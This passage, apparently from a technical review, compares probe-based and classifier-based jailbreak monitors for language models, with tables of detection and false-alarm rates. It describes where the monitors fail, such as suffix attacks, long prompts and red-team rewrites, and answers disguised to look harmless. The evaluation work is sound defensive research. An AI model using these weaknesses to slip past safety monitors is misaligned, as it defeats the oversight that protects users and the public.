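| Llama-2 | 0.950 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 0.938 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 0.881 | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.889 | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

Each row is one probe, and the detection columns differ only in the threshold. On Llama-2, the threshold that gave 95.4% detection also raised false alarms on a fifth of real users' messages. On Llama-3 and Mistral, the threshold reset for a 5% false-alarm rate flagged only about 3% of new messages, so detection at exactly 5% would have been somewhat higher.

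The averages also don't show that some probes failed completely on particular attack families. Vicuna's probe had an AUROC of 0.885 on the SAA family, in which the attacker adds a suffix to the request, but it caught none of those attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. For example, if every attack scored higher than about 88% of the harmless messages but none reached the top 5%, the AUROC would be about 0.88 and the probe would detect no attacks at that rate.

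Biswas also found that the false-alarm rate depends on the kind of harmless text. With its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless standalone prompts, the guard model ProtectAI-v2 flagged 40% of harmless emails and tables, but only 31% of the attacks that hid behaviour-changing instructions in such documents.

The Gemini study shows how checking false alarms on the wrong texts can mislead. Kramár and colleagues used the same training for both linear probes described earlier and varied only the pooling rule at test time. They used no long prompts, known jailbreaks or red-team rewrites for training or for setting thresholds. The next table compares these probes with two non-linear attention probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify the text.

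| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Red-team rewrites missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear, peak of running average | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 1.0% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention, selected version | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
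| Attention, highest-scoring tokens | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 1.9% | 44.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The linear probe that takes the peak catches most of the missed jailbreaks, but it also flags three-quarters of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A developer who tested only ordinary short prompts would miss this problem, because both linear probes flag about 1% of them. The attention probe that catches the most attacks also flags 44% of long harmless prompts.

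A developer needs to report false alarms separately for ordinary traffic, long inputs and harmless texts that resemble attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of errors rather than fixing one false-alarm rate, so the miss rates in different rows are not directly comparable.

### When catching one family costs another

At a fixed false-alarm rate, improving detection of one attack family can reduce detection of others. If refitting turns the probe's weight vector w towards a new family and raises the scores of some harmless texts, the developer has to raise the threshold. Attacks from other families that barely cleared the old threshold may then fall below the new one.

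Tehabsim and colleagues tested for this trade-off with MTK, another of their detectors, which compares a prompt's activations with those of 800 harmful and 800 harmless reference prompts. MTK is not a linear probe, but changing its reference prompts is similar to changing a probe's training data.

With its standard reference prompts and a 5% threshold, MTK missed most SAA attacks on three of the four models. The published SAA prompts all contain the same harmful request, so the misses might have been due to that request rather than the attack method. As a control, the team put 850 different requests into the same format. Detection barely changed, at 11.2% on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. Removing the suffixes from these prompts raised detection to 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, but only to 6.7% on Vicuna, so the suffix caused most of the misses on the two Llama models.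 The team reused old suffixes without adapting them to the new requests, so the control does not show that the 850 prompts would have worked as attacks.

Tehabsim and colleagues then replaced 200 of the harmful reference prompts with SAA examples and reset the threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with other ordinary harmful prompts. The table gives the detection rates.

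| Model | SAA, control | SAA, examples added | Other eleven families, control | Other eleven families, examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100.0% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100.0% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, MTK went from missing nearly every SAA attack to detecting all of them, but its detection of the other families fell by six or seven points. On Llama-2, SAA detection improved and detection of the other families was no lower than the control's. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell slightly and detection of the other families collapsed.

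MTK flags prompts whose pattern of similarity to the reference prompts is unusual, whether or not they are close to harmful ones. A linear probe might therefore not collapse in this way. The experimental design would still suit a retrained probe well, because it compares the added attacks with an equal number of ordinary harmful texts, resets the threshold and scores every family.

Kramár and colleagues ran a related experiment on an attention probe by adding long prompts to its training data. The share of attacks it missed fell from 88% to 1.3% for long attacks, but only from 43% to 36% for red-team rewrites. It missed slightly more known jailbreaks than before (3.3% against 2.4%). Most of the improvement was therefore on long prompts, the kind of input added to training. False alarms rose from 0.3% to 0.6% on ordinary short prompts and from 0% to 1.2% on long ones, so part of the smaller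 gain on rewrites may have come from the probe flagging inputs more readily.

### What the larger classifier contributes

More false alarms are acceptable if a probe's flag only sends the conversation to a second classifier. Kramár and colleagues tested a system in which their selected attention probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of inputs, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars overlapped.

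The team also tested the probe alone, so its results on long attacks and known jailbreaks do not depend on the larger model. Flash alone missed more of both than the probe did, but only about half as many red-team rewrites. The rewriter got no feedback from the probe, because the team had found that ten turns of feedback worked no better than repeating the first attempt.

The study does not test retraining on attacks found by red-teaming, because the team deliberately kept them out of the training data. It also provides little evidence of how well a linear probe could perform. The selected probe is non-linear, and in a side experiment on other datasets, the team's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression in earlier work. The team attributes this gap to training settings tuned for larger probes. The measured probes are research versions, and the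 paper gives no error rates for the probe deployed in Gemini.

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a linear probe for its first stage. Cunningham and colleagues trained a research version of this probe on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The training data were synthetic conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, labelled by a fine-tuned language model. Each conversation had a single label, but the probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, and a harmful conversation may begin harmlessly. The team therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave the highest-scoring stretches the most weight in the loss. They used about a quarter of the available data and found that using more did not help.

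This probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose exchanges had never been used to train classifiers. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. That was almost as low as the rate for a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than that classifier did, even when both refused the same share of WildChat. The test also used a fixed set of exchanges, so nobody was adapting attacks to the probe.

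The production system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team ran it on a month of real traffic in a shadow deployment, which records what a system would flag without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of all traffic to the Haiku classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal.

The low refusal rate therefore comes from the combined system. The probe still affects the final decision, because the system averages the two classifiers' totals with a weight of 0.55 on the probe. On the fixed set of attacks, combining a probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining two fine-tuned classifiers. The team chose the mixing weights on the test data, but equal weights did almost as well. These results are good evidence that the probe adds information as well as saving computation.

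Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the full system. They found one high-risk attack, meaning one that got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They did not attack the probe alone, so the campaign does not show how long the probe would have withstood attack without the classifier.

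The campaign is also weak evidence that adding the probe made the system harder to beat. An earlier two-stage system without a probe had five high-risk attacks in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 1.74 such attacks, and the chance of seeing one or none would be e^−1.74 × (1 + 1.74), or about 48%.

Cunningham and colleagues chose test exchanges only from red-teamers whose work had never entered training, which implies that they had trained classifiers on other red-teamers' exchanges. But they do not report retraining probes on the attacks found in the final campaign, or comparing probes trained with and without red-team attacks. They did respond to earlier attacks by changing what the classifier reads. Some attackers had disguised the model's answers so that they looked harmless without the question, so the team replaced separate input and output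 classifiers with one that reads the answer alongside the question. The rate of high-risk attacks fell from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000, but the difference could be due to chance.
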